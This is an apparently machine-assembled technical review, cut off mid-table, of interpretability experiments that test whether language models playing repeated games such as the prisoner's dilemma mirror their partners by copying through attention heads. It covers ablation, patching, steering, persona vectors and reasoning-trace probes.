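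Value-only ablation, which Sabry and Belz used, keeps the attention weights but sets the value vectors to zero, so the head attends to the same positions but moves no information from them. Zeroing the values at every position is the same as zero ablation, apart from any constant bias. The method is more useful for a single position, such as the partner's last move, because the head can still move information from the others. In some models, several heads share the same value vectors. Sabry and Belz's largest model has 24 heads per layer but only 6 sets of values, so experimenters have to zero the values for the chosen head without changing them for the other heads that share them.

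Attention knockout instead sets selected attention weights to zero before the head normalises them, so the other weights grow to keep the sum at 1. Suppose a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the partner's last move, 30 percent to the agent's own last move and 10 percent to the rest. Blocking the partner's move raises the share of the agent's move to 75 percent, which could make the agent repeat its own last move instead of copying its partner's. Value-only ablation avoids this reweighting, but knockout is better for testing whether a head works through a particular attention pattern.

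Switching off one head can also change where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues therefore froze the attention patterns in some of their ablations, which makes each head's contribution easier to isolate in attention-only models. Freezing works for a head that writes directly to the output, but it misses most of the effect of a previous-token head, which affects the output mainly by changing where an induction head attends.

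### Patching a single move

Activation patching shows what information a component carries. The experimenter runs the model on two records that differ only in the partner's last move and saves the activations from the record in which the partner cooperated. The experimenter then runs the other record again, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and reads the new logit difference. The share of the mirroring effect that this activation carries is

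(Δ(patched) − Δ(partner last defected)) / M.

If the patch raises Δ from 1 to 1.8 and M is 2, the share is 40 percent. The two records must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

It makes sense to start by patching the residual stream at the partner's last move. Before the first layer, patching this position reproduces 100 percent of the effect, because the records differ only there. In later layers, heads move the information elsewhere, so the share falls at this position and rises at the answer position. The search for individual heads can focus on the layers where this happens. If the share at the partner's move falls to zero several layers before the share at the answer rises, some position in between must be holding the information.

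Both activations come from real prompts, so patching usually disturbs the model less than zeroing does. But it still combines one head's activation from a prompt showing cooperation with a model that has otherwise processed defection. Patching is best for locating the copying route, and mean ablation is best for testing whether mirroring depends on it.

Patching can also test whether a head carries a word or its meaning. Suppose L means defect and R means cooperate in one prompt, the meanings are swapped in another, and the partner has just played L in the first. If the experimenter inserts the head's output from the first prompt into the second, a head that carries the word should raise the logit of L. A head that carries "my partner defected" should raise the logit of R, if the model responds to defection by defecting.

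### Controls for an ablation experiment

The standard control switches off the same number of random heads in the same layers. For example, if three of the chosen heads are in layer 24, Crosbie and Shutova also switch off three random heads in layer 24. The control should be repeated many times with new random heads. *Reading Without a Reader* compared each model's top induction head with 24 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/25, or 0.04. The top head stood out in OPT-125m and two Pythia models, but its effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family.

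Switching off random heads can also move the result in the opposite direction. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads increased their measure of in-context learning. The damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction, so context could improve its predictions more.

Layer matching fails when the chosen group is too large. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang tested a group of 443 heads that filled more than half of many layers, so the layer-matched controls had to include 222 of its heads. Switching off these controls removed 90.5 percent of the model's copying, while switching off random sets of the same size from outside the group removed 2.9 percent. In GPT-Neo-125M, switching off even sets from outside the group removed 63.5 percent, so Wang did not count that model as evidence.

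A positive control checks that the procedure can detect a loss of mirroring. For example, the experimenter can block all attention to the word for the partner's last move from every later position, in every head and layer. If the two records differ only in that word, the model must then give the same answer to both, so M must be zero. Any other result means that the code has an error or the prompts differ in some other way.

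Researchers should also ask the ablated model what its partner did last. If it can't answer correctly, the ablation may have removed information that reciprocity also needs. The answer shouldn't be the action word, because the model might need copying heads just to produce it. The prompt could ask for "1" if the partner chose C and "2" if it chose D, with the numbers swapped in half of the trials.

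A general copying task shows how much copying remains. Wang gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and defined the induction gain as

G = average loss on the first copy − average loss on the second.

The model can't predict the first copy, but it can predict the second almost perfectly by copying. In GPT-2 Small, the loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first copy to 0.21 on the second, a gain (G) of 12.40. If an ablation leaves most of G intact, the model can still copy, so mirroring that survives the ablation is weak evidence against the copying hypothesis. Studies should also report the loss on ordinary text to check whether the ablation damaged the model more generally.

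### Ablations on patterns and ordered recall

Crosbie and Shutova ran an early test of induction heads in larger models. In one task, Llama 3 8B saw labelled examples and then had to tell patterned letter sequences from random ones, a kind of task that Doan and colleagues later used. In another task, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Crosbie and Shutova mean-ablated the chosen heads, and also used attention knockout to stop them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten examples, where guessing would give 50.

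| Task | All heads on | Top 1% of induction heads off | Top 3% off | Knockout in top 3% | Random 3% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, as in XHXH | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion, as in VDDD | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding, as in XBVBX | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

On the letter tasks, knockout did nearly as much harm as switching off the whole heads, so most of the heads' contribution depended on the blocked attention. On the word task, it did only a little more than half as much harm as switching them off, probably because the heads also contributed something beyond matching and copying, or because the knockout missed some of the relevant positions.

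Bajaj and colleagues tested whether models continue a sequence in its original order. They listed 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability the model assigned to each word coming next. Averaging over 5,000 random orders removed the effect of words that naturally go together. They studied Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

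Instruction-tuned Mistral, Qwen and Gemma were most likely to predict the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. Mistral gave that word a probability of 4.3 percent with only the strongest induction head switched off, and 1.4 percent with 100 switched off. In Qwen, the probability fell from 0.42 to 0.02 percent. Switching off 100 random heads usually raised the probability, in every model except base Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads normally counteract this kind of recall.

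Switching off more heads did not always reduce copying. In instruction-tuned Gemma, the probability fell to 0.07 percent with 40 induction heads off but was back at 0.16 percent with 80 off. In the base versions of Mistral and Llama, removing induction heads made the models more likely to repeat the last word itself. If something similar happened in a game, suppressing one kind of copying could increase another.

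Llama showed little ordered recall to begin with. The instruction-tuned version gave the next word a probability of only 0.065 percent with one head switched off and 0.060 percent with 100 switched off. The prompt contained only one matching word, whereas a game record repeats whole phrases, so Llama could copy more in a game. An experimenter should check that M is large before trying to remove it.

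Bajaj and colleagues also asked models to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing worked examples. Only Llama and Qwen learned the task reliably, and switching off induction heads hurt both models' performance more than switching off random heads. On the word-list test, switching off induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had a weaker effect, so the heads responsible were evidently spread through the model.

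### Heads that seem to do nothing

Wang's study shows how much copying a model can still do after its most obvious copying heads are switched off. Wang first used the model's weights to estimate how strongly each head's output feeds into later heads, then grouped closely connected heads. In GPT-2 Small, one group of 30 heads contained the five strongest induction heads. Wang mean-ablated different parts of this group and measured how much the induction gain fell.

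| Heads switched off | Share of the induction gain lost |
|---|---|
| The 5 strongest induction heads | 60.8% |
| 1 previous-token head | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of heads matched to the full group destroyed a median of 1.9 percent. The previous-token head and the other 24 heads each seemed unimportant while the rest of the group was working, but removing them together did more damage than removing the five induction heads. Presumably several heads can supply information about the previous token, so the circuit fails only when most of them are removed. The 13.5 percent for the 24 heads could be due to chance, because one of their five random control sets destroyed 36.1 percent.

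Identifying the main heads worked even less well in some larger models. The five strongest induction heads accounted for 4.7 percent of the gain in GPT-2-medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2-large. This may be partly because five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but the top five still accounted for 41.3 percent in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads. Ablating the whole group of induction heads removed 93.4 percent of the gain in GPT-2-medium and 97.1 percent in Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2-large it removed more than 100 percent, so the model predicted the second copy worse than the first. However, that group contained a quarter of the model's heads, and ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Much of the damage was therefore not specific to copying.

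To estimate how much of the copying depends on feed-forward blocks, Wang ranked neurons by how strongly their output feeds into GPT-2 Small's five main induction heads. Switching off the top 100 removed less than 1 percent of the gain, but switching off the top 1,000, or 2.7 percent of all neurons, removed 19.5 percent. Switching off matched random neurons removed 0.1 percent. In Pythia-160m, switching off the top 1,000 removed 37.1 percent of the gain but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. An experiment that switches off only heads can therefore miss part of a copying mechanism.

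### Finding the backup heads

Some heads contribute little until another head fails. Researchers call these backup heads, and they call the compensation self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied them in the name-completion task that McDougall and colleagues had used with GPT-2 Small. The correct name's logit was normally 2.57 higher than the competing name's. Switching off the three main heads that copy the name changed this gap by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads took over. Switching off the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

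Single ablations can't reliably find such heads, because an idle backup looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues' method measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads on and once with them off, and looks for heads whose effect grows. Applied to the mirroring effect, the backup score of a head u would be

B(u) = [M(S off) − M(S and u off)] − [M(intact) − M(u off)],

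where S is the set of copying heads already identified. Suppose M is 2 with every head on, stays at 2 without u, falls to 1.8 without S, and falls to 0.9 without both. The backup score of u is then 0.9, though removing u alone has no effect.

In GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads instead of the three main ones, choosing sets at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The ranking then found the backups no better than chance, so it depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was damaged.

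They also removed the main heads while holding the suspected backup heads at their normal outputs, so the backups could not compensate. The model's preference for the correct name fell sharply. The same step would help in a game because it estimates how much the copying heads contribute before other heads compensate.

### Heads that carry a task

Function-vector heads encode which task to perform rather than which word to produce. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with that average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

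Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but their scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads scored at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Switching off the top induction heads can therefore also switch off function-vector heads, which matter for a different reason. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by leaving the top 2 percent of function-vector heads on while they switched off induction heads, and vice versa.

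In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still harmed it substantially. This weakens Crosbie and Shutova's earlier conclusion, because they had selected heads by induction scores alone. Their results still show that those heads mattered, but they don't show that simple copying was the reason.

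Induction heads were more important for predicting later tokens in ordinary text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was a standard transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. The last two relied more on induction heads than the standard model. In all three, the harm from removing induction heads grew with the length of the preceding text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads levelled off. Experimenters should therefore measure M in both short and long game records.

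A function-vector head in a game might carry the rule "do what the partner did". To look for one, an experimenter could average each head's output over records in which the agent has always mirrored its partner. The partner's last move would be C in half of these records and D in the other half, so that the average favours neither word. The experimenter would then insert this average into records with the agent's past moves shuffled and see whether M rises. Such a head could be essential for mirroring even if it had a low induction score and never copied the partner's word.

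## What has been found inside Llama 3 playing the prisoner's dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have come closest to testing the copying hypothesis inside a language model. They switched off the attention heads in Llama 3 8B that attended most to the opponent's past moves and measured how much the model's choice changed. No other published work seems to have switched off heads in a language model playing a repeated game.

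### Fifty-round games and invented records

They first had pairs of identical models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 10 to 15 runs per model. The models were Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. They summarised each run by its distance from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect, and the distance is

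d = √(2(a² + b²)),

where a and b are the shares of rounds in which each player cooperated. The distance is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

When the prompt asked for a one-word answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Llama 3 8B defected in almost every round, with an average distance of 0.045. In a run where it always took its most probable answer, the distance was 0.040, which means each copy cooperated exactly once.

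An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, reports games between Llama 3 8B and each of the larger models. The distance was 0.063 every time, which is possible only if one player cooperated once and the other twice. Llama 3 8B defected in 98 percent of rounds, so it cooperated once and the larger model twice. The larger model most likely stopped cooperating one round after Llama 3 8B did. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and partner copying all predict this, but own-move persistence does not.

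These larger models would have been the best place to look for copying heads, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ablated heads only in Llama 3 8B. They gave it invented records of 5 to 24 rounds. They told the model to maximise its own payoff, showed it the payoff table and the record, and asked for one word. The prompt also named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, which could have led a model to favour "Defect".

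They then compared the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" as the next word. The prompt had no chat markers, and when Llama 3 8B was left to continue it, the model wrote "Please respond with your answer" instead of either word.

### Switching off five heads

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the words for the opponent's past moves, and set the output of the top five to zero. With all five off, the probability of cooperating changed by 0.041. As a positive control, they switched off every head in one layer, which changed the probability by 0.220.

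The control matters because the May version reported a change of exactly 0.000 for each head and for all five together. Its code had never switched any heads off, so every published value was the baseline. The authors found the error and reran the experiment.

The effect of 0.041 seems small, but it comes from only five of the model's 1,024 heads. Dividing each effect by the number of heads gives about 0.008 per head for the chosen five and 0.007 for the 32 heads in the control layer. This comparison is rough because the effects of heads don't simply add up, but it gives no sign that the chosen heads were special. Random sets of five heads would be a better control. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, used five random sets for each comparison.

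The more serious problem is that the test measured how much the model cooperated, not how much it mirrored its partner, so it can't show whether these heads are responsible for the mirroring.

It is also unclear whether there was much mirroring to remove. Llama 3 8B favoured "Defect" on all 100 prompts of one set, including 50 in which the opponent had always cooperated, so its logit difference was below zero even after cooperation. After a record of defection it was about −0.4 to −0.6, so changing the opponent's record from all defection to all cooperation raised it by at most about 0.6. The paper does not report an average for the cooperative records, and the actual increase could be close to zero.

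The effect of the five heads no longer looks negligible when compared with such a weak response to the opponent. A change of 0.041 in the probability is about 0.17 on the logit difference, more than a quarter of the largest response consistent with these numbers. The heads might account for much of the response or none of it.

The choice of heads and the place where the model answers also make this a weak test of copying. Heads that attend to the opponent's moves are candidates for partner copying, but a head that repeats the agent's own moves would not be selected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not rank heads by induction score. Because the prompt ends in a full stop, a literal induction head that would readily copy moves after "You chose" could have no effect here.

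The result is evidence against the strong claim that a few heads attending to the opponent determine whether this model cooperates. It leaves open whether copying heads produce mirroring in a model that clearly mirrors its opponent.

### Circle and Square

The same paper has better evidence that the record itself affects the choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", and again used records in which both players kept making the same move. The model gave the repeated move a probability of 85 to 93 percent. With the original words and a record of defection, it gave "Defect" only 61 to 64 percent.

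| Labels | Probability of the repeated move | Its logit lead over the other move |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and Square | 85–93% | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Cooperate and Defect, after defection | 61–64% | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Copying could explain both rows. Copying heads treat all words alike, so they might push equally hard towards "Square" and "Defect". If the ordinary meaning of "Cooperate" also adds roughly 1 to 2 logits in favour of that word, the same copying would produce a strong preference with neutral labels and a weak one with the original words.

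Neither player ever changed its move, so the records can't show what kind of copying this would be. When the repeated move was defection, a model that only compared payoffs would choose it too. Giving the two players separate action words would help distinguish these explanations.

An ablation would be most informative under neutral labels, where the model follows the record much more closely, but the paper and its appendices do not include one. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) nevertheless describes the finding as a word-triggered circuit that disengages under neutral labels. The label test shows that the words matter but does not identify a circuit.

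Crayton took the result as a reason to describe games by their payoffs, and asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to write the best policy against a stated mix of opponents. In 17 of 20 games, no well-known strategy such as tit-for-tat was optimal. The model found an optimal policy in all 17 when it could write the policy as a simple list of states and moves. So a language model can work from payoffs when there is no familiar answer to recall. But this model reasoned at length before answering, while Llama 3 8B had to choose at once.

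Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used the neutral labels in live play, in 48 randomly generated games, six of which had the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Their published distances show that when Llama 3 8B always took its most probable answer, each copy made the same move in at least 47 of 50 rounds in all six of those games. In four of them it was the individually better move, and in the other two it was the move that gives both players more when both make it.

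A model would produce such long runs if it tended to repeat its own moves, copied its partner, or reached the same conclusion every round. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could interrupt a run by changing a few past moves in the record and see whether the model returned to its old move.

### The late rise towards cooperation

With the original words, something in the model makes "Cooperate" more likely even when the record shows defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last, to track the probability of each word through the layers. On records of defection, the probability of "Cooperate" reached 95 percent at layer 30, the second-to-last layer, then fell to 39 percent at the last layer.

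Copying from the record can't have caused this rise, because the repeated word in the record was "Defect". Copy suppression might have caused it by lowering the score of "Defect". But copy suppression should also have lowered the score of a repeated "Circle" or "Square", and with those labels the final answer followed the record closely. A bias towards the word "Cooperate" or its meaning fits both results better.

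The pull toward cooperation seems to come from pretraining. In the May version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had suggested that training on human feedback instilled it. They then examined the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, and found an even stronger rise, to about 99 percent. The base model also ended on cooperation, with no correction in the last layer. They now think that the model learned the tendency from human text and that instruction tuning restrains it. They compared the two models on an older set of prompts, but the difference was large.

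Llama 3 70B's readout ended at 82 percent cooperation, which fits its play when it answered in one word, since it always cooperated with its own copy. The paper also says the models rank in the same order by final readout as by their play after written reasoning, and it describes Llama 3 70B as fully cooperative after written reasoning. But the paper's table gives a distance of 0.00 for that condition, which means both players always defected. The claimed match therefore isn't evidence that the readouts predict reasoned play.

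### Steering cooperation

Steering adds something to a model's activity instead of removing part of it, as ablation does. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for a direction in the residual stream that would make Llama 3 8B more cooperative. They added a multiple of this direction at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every position in the prompt. In a separate test, which they call clamping, they held the model's activity along the direction at a fixed value, only at layer 22 and the last position.

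Both methods worked well with the original direction, moving the probability of cooperating from about 38 percent to below 1 percent or above 80 percent. But recomputing the direction from three new sets of prompts gave three vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as each other and were almost perpendicular to the original. The tests also included three random directions. The table gives the probability of cooperating, in percent.

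| Direction | Added at −5 | Added at +10 | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 82 | 0 | 93 |
| Three recomputed directions | 2 to 4 | 12 to 46 | 2 to 5 | 8 to 51 |
| Random direction 1 | 74 | 1 | 79 | 11 |
| Random direction 2 | 13 | 68 | 4 | 6 |
| Random direction 3 | 57 | 19 | 86 | 4 |

The original direction is the only one that moves the choice strongly both ways under both methods. But random directions also have large effects, so a large change in cooperation alone doesn't show that a direction represents cooperation. Two of the three recomputed directions made the model less cooperative at +10, when they should have made it more cooperative. Adding the original direction at +10 also degraded the text the model wrote afterward, while clamping kept the text fluent.

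Even a reliable direction would not settle whether copying explains the mirroring. In the May version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos computed the direction by comparing the model's average activity on records of mutual cooperation with that on records of an opponent's defection. These records also differ in which action word they repeat. The direction might therefore represent a history of cooperation, or only the repetition of the word "Cooperate", which copying heads could use.

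Steering can also act directly on the output by raising the score of one answer. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) controlled for this in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They gave open-weight models 144 one-shot games with two moves each and found a direction that tracked how strongly the payoffs favoured one move over the other. Before steering, they removed the part of the direction that favoured a particular answer letter.

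In two Qwen2.5 models, this removed nearly all the effect of steering at layer 79, so that effect had mostly come from pushing the letter itself. At layer 65, most of the effect remained. Steering there shifted both models towards the better move in all nine of the tested games where, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a move that is better whatever the other does. Results for Llama 3.1 were mixed, and steering in a random direction also affected its choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report no such control for Llama 3.

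The two Qwen models were a base version and its instruction-tuned counterpart. They made the same choice in 96 percent of cases, but only the tuned model's internal payoff signal predicted choices beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted. Similarly, two models could mirror their partners equally often and still differ internally.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait, such as altruism, and researchers can compute one without game records. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. They told the model to give altruistic answers in some cases and self-interested ones in others. The altruism vector was the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of answer.

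In the dictator game, a player divides $100 with someone who has no say. Adding the vector at layer 20 of 28 while the model played raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55. It also made the model cooperate more often in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The dilemmas contained no record of moves, so this vector can't represent the word repeated in such a record, whereas the direction from the Llama 3 study might.

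Steering away from altruism worked less well. Mild steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers in two games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

Altruism affects the general level of cooperation, whereas forgiveness should affect the response to a partner. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tried it on three descriptions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

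- The partner cooperated three times and then defected.
- The partner defected in an earlier round and apologised.
- The partner defected in an earlier round and then cooperated twice to rebuild trust.

Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the steered answers as more forgiving, but in some of these descriptions, steering away from forgiveness also raised the ratings. The ratings could also misrepresent what the model did. In a game about trusting someone who had broken trust before, the steered model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent less money.

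A forgiveness vector could help in studying mirroring. If it works as intended, it should raise cooperation after the partner defects and change little after the partner cooperates, which would shrink the mirroring effect. An altruism vector should raise cooperation in both cases. Testing this requires pairs of game records that differ only in the partner's last move, but the three descriptions also differ in other ways.

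Reciprocity may also depend on what a model expects its partner to do next. Sun and Zhang found that vectors for expecting altruism from others changed the model's predictions about others more than the altruism vector did, so the two kinds of vector are at least partly separate. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) steered three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B, towards a different belief about how often the opponent chose each move. In about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, this moved the models' play closer to how they played against an opponent who matched that belief, which suggests that beliefs about the partner had some influence but not a dependable one.

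### Evidence from other models and games

Sobotka and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the opponent's past moves from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity just before it chose its own move. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, and those from the middle of the game were the hardest. Partner copying and reciprocity both require information about the latest move at this position, so finding it there doesn't favor either explanation. The prominence of the first move is harder to explain by partner copying, which uses only the latest one.

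A preference for one label can hide either kind of response. When the best reply was option A, the models often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but their probabilities were much less decisive when the best reply was B. The models still favored the letter A after the experimenters swapped the labels.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the attention heads of a network that learned an online strategy game by playing itself. One of its 56 heads attended to where the opponent's general probably was, then to the general's true position once it was visible. Most heads had no clear function, and many seemed to change function when the situation changed, for example at first contact with the enemy. These findings come from attention patterns alone. If heads in language models behave similarly, an ablation on records of constant defection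 could miss heads that matter only when a partner changes its move.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports behaviour that neither mirroring nor persistence can explain. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games with moves called A and B. In the prisoner's dilemma without messages between the players, Qwen2.5 7B changed its move 85 percent of the times it could, and Granite 3.3 8B 95 percent. When each player could send one sentence before every round, these rates fell to 13 and 24 percent.

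They also used Harmony, a game in which A is better for each player whatever the other does. Without messages, both Qwen players alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 games. In 73 percent of those, they alternated in step, both playing A, then both B, and so on. In those games, a player that mirrored its partner or repeated itself would have stayed with its first move.

Context-matched copying could keep such a pattern going, because the record soon contains examples of B following A and A following B. It can't account for the first switch, when there is no earlier example to copy. Across all four games in the study, Qwen switched at every opportunity, including the first, in 92 percent of its move sequences without messages. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid the move they have just made. Copy suppression would have that effect, but they did not examine attention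 heads.

In prisoner's dilemma games with messages, removing one direction from Qwen's activity at layer 22 raised switching from 6 to 70 percent, and the model remained confident in each choice. The direction was computed from the difference between messages about mutual benefit and messages about self-interest. The experiment did not test removing random directions, which would be an important check because random directions strongly affected Llama 3.

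Alternation can also look exactly like mirroring. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had two copies of Qwen2.5 32B play 50 rounds, always using each copy's most probable answer. The copies chose different events in every round, and both switched between rounds. From round 2 on, each made the move its partner had just made, and both finished with zero points. They might have been copying, trying to accommodate each other, or alternating.

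## Models that reason before they move

Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested Llama 3 8B by switching off attention heads, the model had to choose its move immediately, so it could copy only from the prompt. A reasoning model writes text between reading the record of past moves and choosing its own, and its attention heads can copy from that text too.

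Suppose a model writes, "In round 6 the opponent chose Defect. It seems to be playing tit-for-tat. Cooperating should win it back, so I will choose Cooperate," and then gives "Cooperate" as its move. Copying could play a part when the model recites round 6, names the opponent's strategy, or repeats its decision as a move. The model might arrive at "tit-for-tat" by comparing several rounds, or it might produce the phrase just because it often appears in text about repeated games.

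Much of this copying would be harmless, since any good reasoner has to recite the record correctly and carry out its own decision. The copying hypothesis requires the partner's word to affect the decision without the model using the payoffs. For example, reciting five defections in a row might make the model more likely to write "Defect" when it states its decision.

### From the stated decision to the move

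Models almost always make the move they have just stated. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and write their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used software to find the decision in the free text, the mismatch for Claude and Gemini appeared to be 22 to 26 percent, because the text often mentioned several possible actions and the software picked the wrong one.

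The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to pay off, the rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In a third of the errors that Wang could classify, the estimates were adequate but the decision contradicted the rule, almost always by being too cautious. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share was 8 percent.

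Attention heads could turn a stated decision into a move by copying it. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied small models trained on the reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They used pairs of questions with different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. In one example, patching the activation at the one word in the reasoning that stated the answer moved the logit difference up to about halfway from one answer to the other.

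The effect was larger when the reasoning had already used the tag that also introduces the final answer. An induction head would need that earlier use of the tag. But the heads that attended most strongly from the answer to the reasoning were mostly not among the models' top induction heads. Models do copy from their own text elsewhere. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes a head in Qwen3-8B that copies a phrase the model has written, "Gary is round", into a later list of facts.

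### A probe after every sentence

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tracked a model's decisions through its reasoning. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five programs: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the payoffs, the ten most recent rounds and a 70 percent chance of another round, but didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

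Defecting is the best reply to the first three programs. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average, while permanent defection earns 5 + 0.7 / (1 − 0.7), or about 7.3. Even after mutual defection, returning to cooperation earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. Against grim trigger, the best move is to cooperate until the first defection and defect from then on.

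Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it a multiple-choice question. For the belief probe, the question was which of the five strategies the opponent was playing, and for the action probe, it was whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. Sobotka and colleagues used trained classifiers as probes instead.

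In round 14 of one game against the program that always cooperates, the model repeated the prompt in its first ten sentences. Its belief in the correct strategy began to rise around sentence 11, where it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. The belief fluctuated while the model reread the record, then settled around sentence 34. Within about five more sentences, the probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high.

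Across all games, the belief settled at a median of 29 percent of the way through the reasoning when the opposing program always defected, and 40 percent when it always cooperated. The median was 67 percent against random play, 82 percent against grim trigger and 88 percent against tit-for-tat. The action settled at a median of 98 percent.

They also tested whether changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. They did for every opponent, but the difference between the two standardised coefficients was modest, ranging from 0.032 for grim trigger to 0.168 for the program that always cooperates. This order does not prove that the belief caused the action, because rereading an old round could have changed the belief first and the action later.

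The late settling is still evidence against direct copying from the record at the final step. The whole record was in the prompt before the model began writing. If the model had copied its move directly from the record, the action probe's output should have been much the same at the start as at the end.

There is reason to doubt that the decision forms so late. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied the same model on mathematics problems, points out a weakness of forced early answers. A model may reliably write a crucial sentence near the end of its reasoning, so forcing an answer before that sentence can make the outcome look undecided when it was already predictable.

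Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue 100 times from each point and compared the final answers. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, which had mattered most with forced answers. In a game, if 95 of 100 continuations from the twentieth sentence ended in defection, the decision would be nearly fixed at that point, regardless of the action probe's output.

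Late settling may also be typical of this model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations. In the full DeepSeek-R1, they could read the answers to easy factual questions long before the text revealed them, but the answers to hard science questions became readable only at about the same pace as the text revealed them. In the 14-billion-parameter version, even the answers to the easier questions became readable only late.

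### Where the first preference comes from

Against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is the best move, the action probe's probability of cooperation fell from 0.713 before any reasoning to 0.352 after the complete reasoning. The results against the other opponents make it unlikely that the high starting value came from the model copying its partner or recognising the strategy.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after reasoning | Probability of cooperating, before → after |
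|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 73% → 17% |
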